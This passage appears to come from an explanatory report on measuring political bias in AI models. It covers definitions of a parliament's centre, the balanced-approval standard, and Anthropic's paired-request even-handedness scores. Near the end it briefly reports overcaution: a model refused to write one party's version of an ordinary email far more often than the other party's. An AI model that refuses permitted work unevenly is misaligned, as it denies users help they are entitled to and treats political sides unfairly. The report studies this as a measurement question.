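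Researchers can also compare the direction of an effect across countries. Chen and colleagues found that naming a right-wing party reduced support for a motion in all three parliaments they studied, and that finding doesn't depend on a score of 7 meaning the same thing in the Dutch data as in the Norwegian data. The size of the reduction is harder to compare because the motions and parties differ.

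To support the claim that a model is half a point further left in Norway than in the Netherlands, a researcher would have to correct the party ratings with vignettes, choose motions on similar issues, and check that the gap remains when the model reads both sets of motions in one language, using two independent translations.

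## Whether the range of parties is a fair standard of neutrality

Calling a model left-leaning implies that there is a neutral point to its right. Studies built on legislative records usually count a model as neutral if its position is near the middle of the parties in parliament. This standard has advantages over a questionnaire's zero point, but the middle of a parliament is hard to define.

### The case for the party standard

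Voters chose the parties in parliament, while any other list of acceptable political views comes from someone with less authority, such as a company or the author of a questionnaire. A researcher who dislikes a party also can't leave it out unnoticed, because its seats are on the public record.

Parliamentary voting records are public and dated. Anyone can check how a party voted on a motion, and the party cast that vote before the researcher designed the test. Members of parliament from every side, rather than researchers, write the motions used as test items. By contrast, someone had to make up the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, and a different selection could have moved its zero point. Researchers still choose the country and the years, and a party that proposes more motions has more influence on the result, but others can easily repeat the test with a different selection.

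Perhaps the best argument for using the range of parties is that elections settle which views are too marginal to count. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, compare this problem to the one Wikipedia's editors face when they decide which positions are "fringe". They suggest including a position when enough people hold it, not when it seems plausible in the abstract. Elections already apply such a rule. In the Netherlands, a party enters the 150-seat House if it wins enough votes for one seat, or about 0.67 per cent of the vote.

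### Where the centre of a parliament lies

Suppose a parliament has five parties, at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 on a left–right scale from 0 to 10, with 30, 25, 10, 20 and 15 seats. There are at least three ways to find its centre:

- The party average counts every party equally: (2 + 4 + 5 + 7 + 9) / 5 = 5.4.
- The seat-weighted average counts every member equally: (30 × 2 + 25 × 4 + 10 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 15 × 9) / 100 = 4.85.
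- The median seat is the position of the middle member when all 100 line up from left to right. The 50th and 51st both belong to the party at 4, so the median is 4.

A model at 4.7 is left of centre by the first two definitions and right of centre by the third.

None of the three is simply correct. The party average changes when parties split. If the party at 9 split into two parties, both still at 9, the average would rise to 6 even though no member had changed their mind. The seat-weighted average avoids that problem, but it moves whenever a party at the edge becomes more extreme.

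A theoretical argument for using the median seat is that its position is a good guess at what the parliament would pass. If members always prefer the proposal closer to their own position, a proposal at the median, 4, beats any other in a majority vote. It would beat one at 5 by 55 votes to 45, and one at 3 by 70 to 30. But the median does not reflect how far away the losing side is. It would still be 4 if every party to its right moved to 10.

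Electoral rules can move the centre too. Suppose the country stops sharing out seats in proportion to votes and instead gives each district's seat to the candidate with the most votes. The party at 9 still wins 15 per cent of the vote but doesn't come first in any district, and its 15 seats go to the party at 7.

| Definition of the centre | Before | After | Where a model at 4.7 falls |
|---|---|---|---|
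| Midpoint of the scale | 5 | 5 | Left both times |
| Party average | 5.4 | 4.5 | Left, then right |
| Seat-weighted average | 4.85 | 4.55 | Left, then right |
| Median seat | 4 | 4 | Right both times |

By two of the four definitions, the model has crossed the centre, although neither its answers nor the voters' opinions have changed.

A party's share of seats can differ widely from its share of votes. In the UK in 2024, Reform UK won 14.3 per cent of the vote and five of the 650 seats, while the Liberal Democrats won 12.2 per cent and 72 seats. A seat-weighted average would give the Liberal Democrats about 14 times as much influence on the centre as Reform UK, which got more votes. Weighting parties by votes would reduce the problem but not remove it, because people often avoid voting for a party they expect to lose in their district.

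### What the parties leave out

Parties offer fixed sets of positions that many people wouldn't choose. Stray and colleagues asked Americans about four issues each from a list of 20. The main pattern in the answers ran from liberal to conservative, but views on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to it, and many people gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers. Someone who wants stronger unions and more executions may find no party that agrees with them on both.

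Some views never reach a vote. If every party in a parliament supports membership of a military alliance, the parliament's motions won't show it if a fifth of the public wants to leave. A model that dismissed those people's arguments would still pass a neutrality test based on the parties' positions.

The centre also moves over time. In 1996, the US House of Representatives voted 342 to 67 for the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. In 2022, it voted 258 to 169 to repeal the act. A model that favoured recognition would have been far from the centre of the House in 1996 and on the winning side in 2022. Defenders of the party standard can reasonably reply that a democratic centre ought to move when opinion does, but a score then describes only a model's distance from the politicians of a particular period.

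#### When the parties disagree about a fact

In the debate about the Norvik maternity ward, Karl Lind says that the ward has too few births to be safe. Whether mothers and babies suffer more complications in small wards is a question for medical research. Three parties saying yes and two saying no doesn't make it an open question. Whether a given extra risk is worth accepting to spare families a two-hour drive is a question of values, so the range of party views is relevant. A model that took the middle position on both questions might be balanced on the question of values but wrong on the medical one.

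Researchers could drop motions that depend on a disputed fact, but they would lose a lot of material. Stray and colleagues argue that most real controversies combine facts and values, partly because people disagree about which sources to trust. For their own study they chose policy questions, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoided purely factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing.

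### Why a centrist model can still be unfair

In the example, the party at 5 has only ten of the 100 seats. A model whose answers match that party's positions will differ to some extent from the parties that hold the other 90. Centrism is one political position among several, and people on the left and the right can both object to it.

Suppose Model A gives the same opinions as the party at 5. It writes excellent speeches for that party, but adds warnings and caveats to speeches for the parties at 2 and 9. When asked to vote, Model B always sides with the party at 2, yet it writes equally good speeches for all five parties. Model A does better by the party standard, but Model B is more even-handed and would be more useful to a supporter of the party at 9 who needed a speech.

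Which of these matters more depends partly on what people ask for. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75 per cent of US conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, touched on politics or social issues, but only about 0.01 per cent included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people who asked about the election wanted information, but that they were much more likely to want help choosing in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A ballot measure is quite similar to a motion, so a lean in a model's votes could matter more there than the overall figure suggests.

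### Balanced approval

Researchers can ask people on opposing sides what they think of a model's answer instead of calculating a centre. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. Under this standard, the best answer to a controversial question is approved by the same percentage of people on both sides, and that percentage is as high as possible. People approve of an answer if they would say it fairly includes their view.

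Stray rejected a simpler definition, in which a neutral model never changes anyone's mind, because people sometimes ought to change their minds when they learn something new. A model trained to prevent that would have to hide good arguments or even lie.

The later study by Stray and colleagues makes the idea precise. Each possible answer *y* gets an approval score from each side, *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*). An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Of the answers on the frontier, the most neutral is the one with the smallest difference:

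|*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|

Suppose people who want to keep the Norvik ward open and people who want to close it rate four answers from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Approval from those for keeping it | Approval from those for closing it |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for keeping the ward | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Argues for closing it | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Gives the best case for each side | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Refuses to discuss the subject | 0.40 | 0.40 |

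The refusal has the smallest difference, but both sides prefer the answer that presents each side's case, so the refusal isn't on the frontier. The two-sided answer is the most neutral of the four.

#### A test with 7,434 people

Stray and colleagues tried this on 20 American controversies, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue, they picked one survey question to divide people into two sides and adapted ten Reddit posts into prompts, ranging from strongly for to strongly against. Five models answered all 200 prompts in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote a one-sided answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs.

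The 7,434 participants each gave their own position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated each answer on seven statements, such as "This AI response is fair", which produced 208,152 ratings. The table uses the statement "I approve of this AI response", scored from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree".

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | On the frontier (of 20 issues) | Most neutral (of 20 issues) |
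|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |

Four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives when they answered in their usual way. Grok's average scores from the two sides are nearly equal, but on 19 of the 20 issues another answer was better for at least one side and no worse for the other. Grok also pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation, which the averages don't show.

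Each side liked the balanced answers only slightly less than answers that agreed with it. The difference was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 per cent for conservatives on abortion. One-sided answers scored about 0.75 with the side they supported and less than 0.5 with the other. Some participants rejected the idea of balance itself. One complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the question didn't have two sides.

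This is good evidence that opponents can accept the same answer, though the approval was mild. The score of 0.68 is above the scale's midpoint of 0.5 but a little below 0.75, which means "agree". All the participants were in the United States, and GPT-5.4 wrote all the balanced answers.

People may approve of an answer that is inaccurate. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push models towards the facts, but they haven't tested this. People with strong opinions also tend to see even fair coverage as biased against them. If one side does this more than the other, an answer would have to favour that side to win equal approval.

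### Paired opposing requests

Anthropic uses a different test, which Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes. It gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, for example to argue that the Norvik ward should stay open and to argue that it should close. Another model then compares the two responses on three measures:

- Even-handedness is whether both responses are equally helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
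- Opposing perspectives is whether the responses acknowledge the other side's arguments.
- Refusals count how often the model declines to help.

The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The nine types of task include essays, stories, jokes and requests to assess evidence. These are the even-handedness scores that Anthropic has published for a selection of models:

| Published | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
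| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 94.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.3% |

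The April scores come from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) and the September ones from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. If each score is roughly the share of pairs that pass, Mythos 5 failed about 69 of the 1,350 pairs and Mythos 5.1 about 23. Most of the improvement was on requests for funny stories with a political message and requests to persuade the user.

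Comparisons across dates need some care because not every model was tested with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. In November 2025, the Claude models had one that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. The two Mythos scores also come from tests without one.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run website, reports that Anthropic scored three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, at 99 per cent in October. The site also tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 pairs of its own. Graders from outside Anthropic counted 34 to 36 of the pairs as even-handed, but 36 pairs are too few to tell 90 per cent from 99. Repeating a single pair can reveal more. In one such test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined to write the Republican version of an email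 to a neighbour seven times out of ten, and the Democratic version once.

#### Whether the grader can be trusted

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the November 2025 results, so a Claude model was judging other Claude models. Anthropic checked a sample with other graders, and GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on the even-handedness of 92 per cent of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise reached 85 per cent agreement, so the models were more consistent than people, but not necessarily more accurate.

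The two graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude Appendix*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A grader that passes such pairs will give a model a higher score than a grader that fails them.

Some independent evidence suggests that the test detects political slant. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on responses written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The model's even-handedness score fell from 82.0 to 49.8 per cent. When they labelled each training response with its true viewpoint and then asked the model for unbiased writing, it scored 64.8 per cent, compared with 49.4 per cent when the labels were shuffled. The slant of the training text must therefore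 explain at least part of the drop. Because that text leaned in both directions, a model can probably become much less even-handed without moving far to the left or right on average. However, Claude models wrote the training text and graded the results, which could have affected the size of the differences.

Paired requests and balanced approval measure different things. A completely one-sided essay can pass a paired-request test if the other side gets an equally good one, but it does badly on balanced approval, where both sides judge the same answer. Llama 4 Maverick scored far below the other models on paired requests, but the gap between its approval from liberals and from conservatives was about the same as GPT-5.4's.

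### Someone still has to choose the sides

Neither test requires defining a political centre, but each requires a list of sides. Stray and colleagues picked the 20 issues by hand and divided people into two sides on each. On abortion, one side includes both people who want it to be legal in all cases and people who want it to be legal in most. An answer could satisfy that side on average while annoying half of the people on it.

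They suggest that researchers could find the sides from opinion data. A program would choose *k* positions to represent a population of *n* people, so that every like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people gets fair representation. In a population of 1,000, a group needs 500 members for that guarantee if there are two positions, and 200 if there are five. Someone still has to choose *k*, decide whose opinions to include and define "like-minded".

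A standard of neutrality also needs to specify how much weight each side gets. Maximum equal approval counts two sides equally even if 90 per cent of the public supports one of them. Stray and colleagues defend this as a protection for minorities, although their method also allows approval in proportion to each side's size. Researchers face much the same choice between the party average and the seat-weighted average.

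Anthropic's pairs mainly concern American politics, and the overall score counts every pair equally, regardless of how much the public cares about the topic. The company lists both as limitations. In a parliament with five parties, comparing every party with every other would take ten pairs per topic. Pairing only left against right would miss disputes that don't follow that divide, such as those over European integration.

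Paired requests are also a problem when the facts favor one side, because the grader looks for evidence of similar strength in both responses. If nearly all the medical research supported closing small maternity wards, an honest model couldn't make the two cases equally strong, since that would require withholding evidence for closing a ward or exaggerating the evidence for keeping it open.

Party records can help researchers choose the sides. Stray and colleagues mention legislative votes as one way to find issues that divide people. A researcher could select motions that split a parliament, treat the parties that voted for and against as the two sides, and ask a model to make the case for each. Supporters of those parties could then rate the arguments. Researchers still wouldn't have to write the items, which is the main advantage of parliamentary records, and nobody would have to say where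 the centre is.

### Uses that don't need a centre

Most of these objections do not apply to tests of whether a model serves parties equally. If a model's summaries preserve 80 per cent of the points made by the party at 2 and 60 per cent of those made by the party at 9, the gap is 20 percentage points whether the centre is at 4 or 5.4. The position of the centre also does not affect tests that change the party name on a motion, or comparisons of which of two models votes further to the left.

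These tests still cover only the parties in the record, so they would not show whether a model serves a party without seats worse. Researchers should treat the parties in parliament as a minimum and add others that won a reasonable share of the vote, using their manifestos if they have no speeches. Disputed facts are less of a problem for summaries, because an accurate summary attributes a speech's false claims to the speaker. If the model also adds corrections, one party may be corrected more often simply because it makes more false claims, so researchers should count corrections separately.

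Measuring lean requires a centre, and the best a researcher can do is name the one used and try several. Others can check a claim such as "left of the median seat in the Dutch House of 2022–2024" because it gives the reference point, which "left-leaning" does not. In the five-party example, the centre ranges from 4 to 5.4 depending on the definition. A model at 3 is left of centre by every definition and a model at 6 is right of centre, so the choice matters only for models in between. On the Dutch motions, Chen and Elderson Nosti's models scored between about 4 and 6 on left–right, so the definition could decide which side of the centre some of them fall on.
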